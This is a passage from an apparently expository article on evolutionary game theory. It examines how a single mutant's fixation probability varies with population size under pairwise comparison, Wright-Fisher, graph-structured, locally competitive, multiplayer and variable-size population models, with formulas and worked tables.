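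In a well-mixed population, picking a resident and then a mutant is as likely as picking them in the opposite order, so these chances cancel from the ratio. With δ_k for the mutants' payoff advantage when there are k of them,

γ_k = (1 + e^(−βδ_k)) / (1 + e^(βδ_k)) = e^(−βδ_k)

Only payoff differences matter now. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs changes nothing, and payoffs can be negative.

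The large-population calculation for the Moran process needs only a new first step. The payoff advantage is

δ_k = (b − d) + [(a − b)(k − 1) − (c − d)k]/(N − 1)

Write q for e^(−β(b−d)). For large N, the ratio is then approximately

γ_k ≈ q[1 + β((c − d)k − (a − b)(k − 1))/N]

This has the same form as before, with u = β(c − d) and v = β(a − b). Multiplying the ratios, summing the products and taking the reciprocal therefore gives

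ρ_N ≈ (1 − q) − Δ/N, with Δ = βq[(c − d) − q(a − b)]/(1 − q)

A positive limit is equal to 1 − e^(−β(b−d)), and the curve rises towards it if

c − d > (a − b)e^(−β(b−d))

The Moran condition has (d/b)² in place of the exponential. One factor of d/b arises because the Moran process depends on payoff changes as proportions of fitness. Update rules that depend only on payoff differences have no corresponding factor.

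The integral I also becomes simpler, because ln γ(x) is now a straight line:

I = β(c + d − a − b)/2

In an anti-coordination game, the mutant's fixation probability therefore has a positive limit when a + b exceeds c + d. In the game [0.1, 10, 1.1, 8], for example, it tends to 0.865 under pairwise comparison with β = 1 but to zero under the Moran process.

For the first step, from N = 2 to N = 3, comparing the two denominators gives a rise exactly when

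e^(β(c−d)/2) > 1 + e^(β(c−(a+b)/2))

For the dove among hawks, [5.5, 5, 6, 3], this holds once β is above about 0.64. The full formula gives:

| N | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.350 | 0.532 |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 0.575 | 0.837 |
| 50 | 0.614 | 0.855 |
| Limit | 0.632 | 0.865 |

At β = 0.5 the dove's fixation probability still has a minimum, but at β = 1 it starts rising with the first added hawk. A dove's curve cannot start with a rise under the Moran process, because that requires a or b to be the largest payoff. Pires and Broom report that pairwise comparison can produce all eight of their shapes, but they do not list which payoff orderings produce each shape. The dove example shows that their table for the Moran process cannot be used to work this out.

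Pairwise comparison also makes it easier to prove that a lone cooperator's fixation probability in the donation game falls with every increase in population size, at every β. With benefit B and cost C, a cooperator's payoff is lower than a defector's by C + B/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. The denominator of the fixation probability is therefore a sum of terms e^(β[jC + jB/(N−1)]), with j running from 0 to N − 1. Term j + 1 in the denominator for N + 1 is larger than term j in the denominator for N, because its exponent contains an extra C and (j + 1)/N is at least j/(N − 1). The denominator for N + 1 also has a leading 1, so it is larger overall. For cooperators under the Moran process, the evidence beyond the first step is still a numerical search.

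### Replacing a whole generation at once

In the Wright-Fisher process, N offspring replace all N individuals at once. Each offspring independently has a mutant parent with a probability equal to the mutants' share of total fitness. The number of mutants can jump from any value to any other, so the formula with products of ratios no longer applies. Finding the exact fixation probability requires solving N − 1 linear equations for each population size.

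Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2017), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, proved bounds for mutants that play a dominant strategy. From some population size onwards, the fixation probability of a single mutant lies between

(1 − s)/(1 − s^N) and (1 − t)/(1 − t^N)

Here s = e^(−2(1−γ_max)) and t = e^(−2(1−γ_min)/γ_min), where γ_max and γ_min are the largest and smallest values that the fitness ratio takes or approaches. Both bounds have the form of the constant-fitness formula and fall as N grows.

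They also found the limit. While mutants are rare, each leaves a random number of offspring with a Poisson distribution and mean λ = b/d, using the transformed payoffs when w is below 1. The limit is 1 − z, where z is the solution between 0 and 1 of

z = e^(−λ(1−z))

Chumley and colleagues conclude that an advantageous mutant's fixation probability depends only weakly on population size, in the sense that it stays above a positive constant. This does not establish whether the probability rises or falls as the population grows. In their example, the game [4, 2, 3, 1] with w = 0.3, the bounds in large populations are 0.111 and 0.451, which are far enough apart to allow almost any curve between them.

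With the transformed payoffs [1.9, 1.3, 1.6, 1], the fixation probability in a population of two is 1/(1 + (c/b)²) = 0.398. In a population of three, mutants and residents have equal fitness at every stage, so the probability is exactly 1/3. The probability approaches 0.423 as the population grows. The curve must therefore fall and later rise, even though both bounds only fall.

Chumley and colleagues' simulations suggest that most of the rise comes after N = 10. They started runs with one to ten mutants and fitted a single number to the results at each population size. The single-mutant probability, estimated from these fits rather than measured directly, is 0.302 at N = 10, 0.409 at N = 100 and 0.422 at N = 10,000. The increase up to N = 100 is far larger than the sampling error of 10,000 runs. The Moran condition also predicts a final rise for this game, although the Moran limit is only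 0.231.

### Circles and stars

On a graph, individuals play only against their neighbours, and their offspring replace only those neighbours. Broom and colleagues derived exact fixation probabilities for any two-strategy game on a circle, a star and a complete graph (the well-mixed population), with selection at birth as in the Moran process.

On a circle, the descendants of one mutant always form an unbroken arc, and only the individuals at its ends can change the number of mutants. The first ratio is (c + d)/(2b), the last is 2c/(a + b), and every ratio in between is (c + d)/(a + b). None of them depends on N. An extra resident simply inserts one more copy of the middle ratio, and subtracting the denominators for N and N + 1 shows that the probability rises when

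2c(a + b) > (c + d)(a + b + 2c)

This is the condition in Theorem 3, but on a circle it applies to each increase in N. The fixation probability therefore keeps rising or keeps falling as N grows, depending on whether it rises or falls from N = 2 to N = 3.

On a circle, the stag hunter [50, 1, 18, 2] meets the condition, so its fixation probability rises steadily from 0.0526 to a limit of 0.0573 instead of peaking and then tending to zero, as it does in a well-mixed population. The dove fails the condition, and its probability falls from 0.455 to 0.137 without the recovery it has in a well-mixed population. It doesn't recover because extra hawks on the far side of the circle never meet the hawks next to the dove, so they cannot lower those hawks' payoffs.

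A star has one hub connected to all the other individuals, which are called leaves. There the chance of takeover can rise even without a game. For a mutant with constant fitness r = 2 that starts at a random position, Broom and colleagues' formula gives:

| N | Well mixed | Star |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.533 | 0.576 |
| 5 | 0.516 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.653 |
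| 50 | 0.500 | 0.728 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.750 |

A mutant that starts at the hub of a large star is almost certain to be lost, because so many leaves are competing to replace it. The chance of starting there is 1/N, so this kind of loss becomes rarer as the star grows. A mutant on a leaf benefits from its fitness twice, first when its offspring competes for the hub and again when that offspring reproduces from the hub. In the limit of large N, 1/r² therefore replaces 1/r in the fixation probability.

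With game payoffs, the corresponding limit for a dominant mutant is 1 − cd/b² when c ≤ b. For the Prisoner's Dilemma defector [2, 4, 1.9, 2.1], this limit is 0.751, compared with 0.475 in a well-mixed population. The payoff c matters here even while mutants are rare, because every resident leaf plays against a mutant at the hub.

Other work on graphs provides less information about the shape of the curve. Ren and Xu (2014), in *Modelling the Effects of Selection Temperature and Mutation on the Prisoner's Dilemma*, plotted the fixation probability of a single cooperator on a star graph under pairwise comparison. With a mutation rate of 1/4,000, this probability falls as the star grows. The curve turns slightly at a mutation rate of 0.95, but at that rate almost every offspring has a random strategy, so a population of cooperators need not descend from the original cooperator.

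*Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) gives a formula for the fixation probability that includes both N and the number of neighbours. When selection is weak enough, this probability always falls as N grows, as it does in the first-order formula for well-mixed populations.

### Competition among a few neighbours

Even in a well-mixed population, constant fitness guarantees a falling curve only under some update rules. Suppose that a random individual dies first and the survivors then compete to fill the vacancy in proportion to their fitness. The fixation probability of a mutant with constant fitness r is now

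(1 − 1/N)(1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^−(N−1))

For r = 2, the fixation probability falls from 0.5 at N = 2 to 0.427 at N = 5, then rises to 0.451 at N = 10 and approaches 0.5. If r is above 3, it rises from N = 2 onward. With two individuals, whichever one survives fills the vacancy, so fitness makes no difference. Each additional individual adds a candidate to fill the vacancy, so fitness has more influence on the outcome.

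Herrerías-Azcué, Pérez-Muñuzuri and Galla (2018), in *Stirring does not make populations well mixed*, found a much deeper minimum when competition is local. They simulated individuals carried by a chaotic flow, like bacteria in a stirred tank. When one dies, only those within a certain distance compete to replace it. The connectivity is the probability that two randomly chosen individuals are within that distance. With fast stirring, all pairs of individuals meet equally often over time, but each competition still involves only a few individuals.

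For r close to 1, they found that the usual constant-fitness formula works if an effective fitness replaces r:

r_eff = r − (r − 1)h

Here h is the average of 1 divided by the number of neighbours, taken over individuals that have at least one neighbour. If most of these individuals have only one neighbour, h and r_eff are both close to 1. The mutant then behaves almost like a neutral one, because the only candidate for a vacancy fills it whatever its fitness.

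At fixed connectivity, a larger population is also a denser one. Small populations offer almost no competition, so the mutant's chances fall roughly like 1/N. As neighbourhoods fill up, h shrinks, selection starts to favour the mutant, and its chances recover. For r = 1.05 and a connectivity of 0.07, the formula gives:

| N | Effective fitness | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.015 | 0.057 |
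| 50 | 1.031 | 0.0384 |
| 60 | 1.034 | 0.0382 |
| 100 | 1.041 | 0.0404 |
| 1,000 | 1.049 | 0.047 |
| Limit | 1.05 | 0.0476 |

Herrerías-Azcué and colleagues found the same kind of minimum in their simulations, but the minimum depends on what is held fixed as the population grows. If the interaction distance shrinks so that the average number of neighbours stays constant, the effective fitness hardly changes with N and the fixation probability falls as N increases.

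The minimum also depends on which event selection acts in. Herrerías-Azcué and colleagues compared six versions of the process and found that the conventional formula is accurate when selection acts only in the first event, where the whole population competes. The formula fails in the four versions where neighbours compete in the second event. In the Moran process, selection acts only in the first event, so limited connectivity does not give its constant-fitness curve a minimum.

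### Games with more than two players

In a game with groups of n players, fitness can rise and fall several times as mutants become more common. Pires and Broom expect this to produce new shapes for the curve of fixation probability against population size, because in a two-player game γ_k can move in only one direction as k increases.

Some multiplayer games add nothing new. In a linear public goods game, each contributor pays 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by F and divides equally among the group. If chance forms the groups, a contributor's average payoff disadvantage is

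(1 − F/n) + [F(n − 1)/n]/(N − 1)

This is the cooperator's disadvantage in a donation game with C = 1 − F/n and B = F(n − 1)/n. The proof for cooperators under pairwise comparison therefore also applies to contributors whenever F is at most n, which includes every case where contributing is a sacrifice in a large population.

If F is larger than n, the result can be the opposite. For example, suppose groups have five members, F = 10 and β = 1. In a population of five, everyone shares the same pot and free-riders always earn 1 more than contributors, so a lone contributor takes over with probability 0.012. This probability rises to 0.111 at N = 9, where the two strategies earn the same, and to 0.440 at N = 20, and it approaches 0.632 as N grows further. It rises because, in larger populations, a smaller fraction of a contributor's competitors share in its contribution.

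For nonlinear games, the test for a final rise still works if the limit is positive and the later terms of the denominator vanish. The payoffs b and d become the payoffs to a mutant and a resident whose co-players are all residents. The differences a − b and c − d become n − 1 times the change in each of these payoffs when a mutant replaces one resident co-player. Groups with two or more mutant co-players are too rare to affect the 1/N correction.

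Most of the extra variety should therefore appear in small and medium-sized populations. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* supports this with a theorem about populations that start with a given fraction of mutants. Apart from borderline cases, their fixation probabilities in the large-population limit follow the pattern of either constant fitness or a two-player coordination game. More complicated patterns can occur at finite N, but they disappear as N grows.

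### Populations that change size

When the population size varies, "a larger population" can mean one that starts larger or one that the environment can sustain at a larger size. Czuppon and Traulsen (2018), in *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, separated the two. In their model, individuals reproduce at a constant rate and die partly through competition, and higher game payoffs mean fewer deaths. One parameter sets the scale of the long-run population size, and the starting size can be chosen freely.

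In one weak-selection analysis, the fixation probability is the mutants' initial share plus a selection term. For a given initial share, a larger starting population increases the size of that term but never changes its sign, so it strengthens the effect of selection whether selection favors or opposes the mutants.

However, a single mutant's initial share of the population shrinks as residents are added. When selection is weak enough for the approximation to hold, this decrease outweighs the change in the selection term, so a larger starting population lowers the mutant's fixation probability. The extra residents are also temporary, because the population soon returns to the size its environment supports.

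Mutants can change the population size themselves, for example by using more food per individual. Joshi, Halder and colleagues studied this in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (2026), using a Wright-Fisher process where mutants have a constant advantage s. The population size starts at N and changes with the mutants' share, reaching a different value at fixation. As usual, the fixation probability is about 1/N in very small populations and 2s in very large ones.

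Between the extremes, a mutant that reduces the population can do much worse than 2s. The effect is strongest when the size follows the harmonic mean, so that even a small share of mutants causes a large drop. Since the fixation probability must return to 2s in very large populations, it has to rise again. Applying the diffusion method to s = 0.01 and a mutant that eventually cuts the population to a tenth gives:

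| N before the mutation | Fixation probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.0139 |
| 365 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 | 0.0116 |
| 10,000 | 0.0189 |
| Limit | 0.0198 |

The mutant has the same advantage in every row. When the population starts at a few hundred, the mutant's spread shrinks it enough for chance to outweigh selection. A population that starts at 10,000 is still large enough for selection to outweigh chance even after it shrinks to a tenth of that size.

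A mutant that enlarges the population has a fixation probability above 2s at intermediate population sizes, but this effect alone does not make the probability increase with population size. When the population grows in proportion to the mutants' share, Joshi and colleagues find that the fixation probability falls as 1/N at first, then more slowly as 1/√N, before levelling off at 2s.
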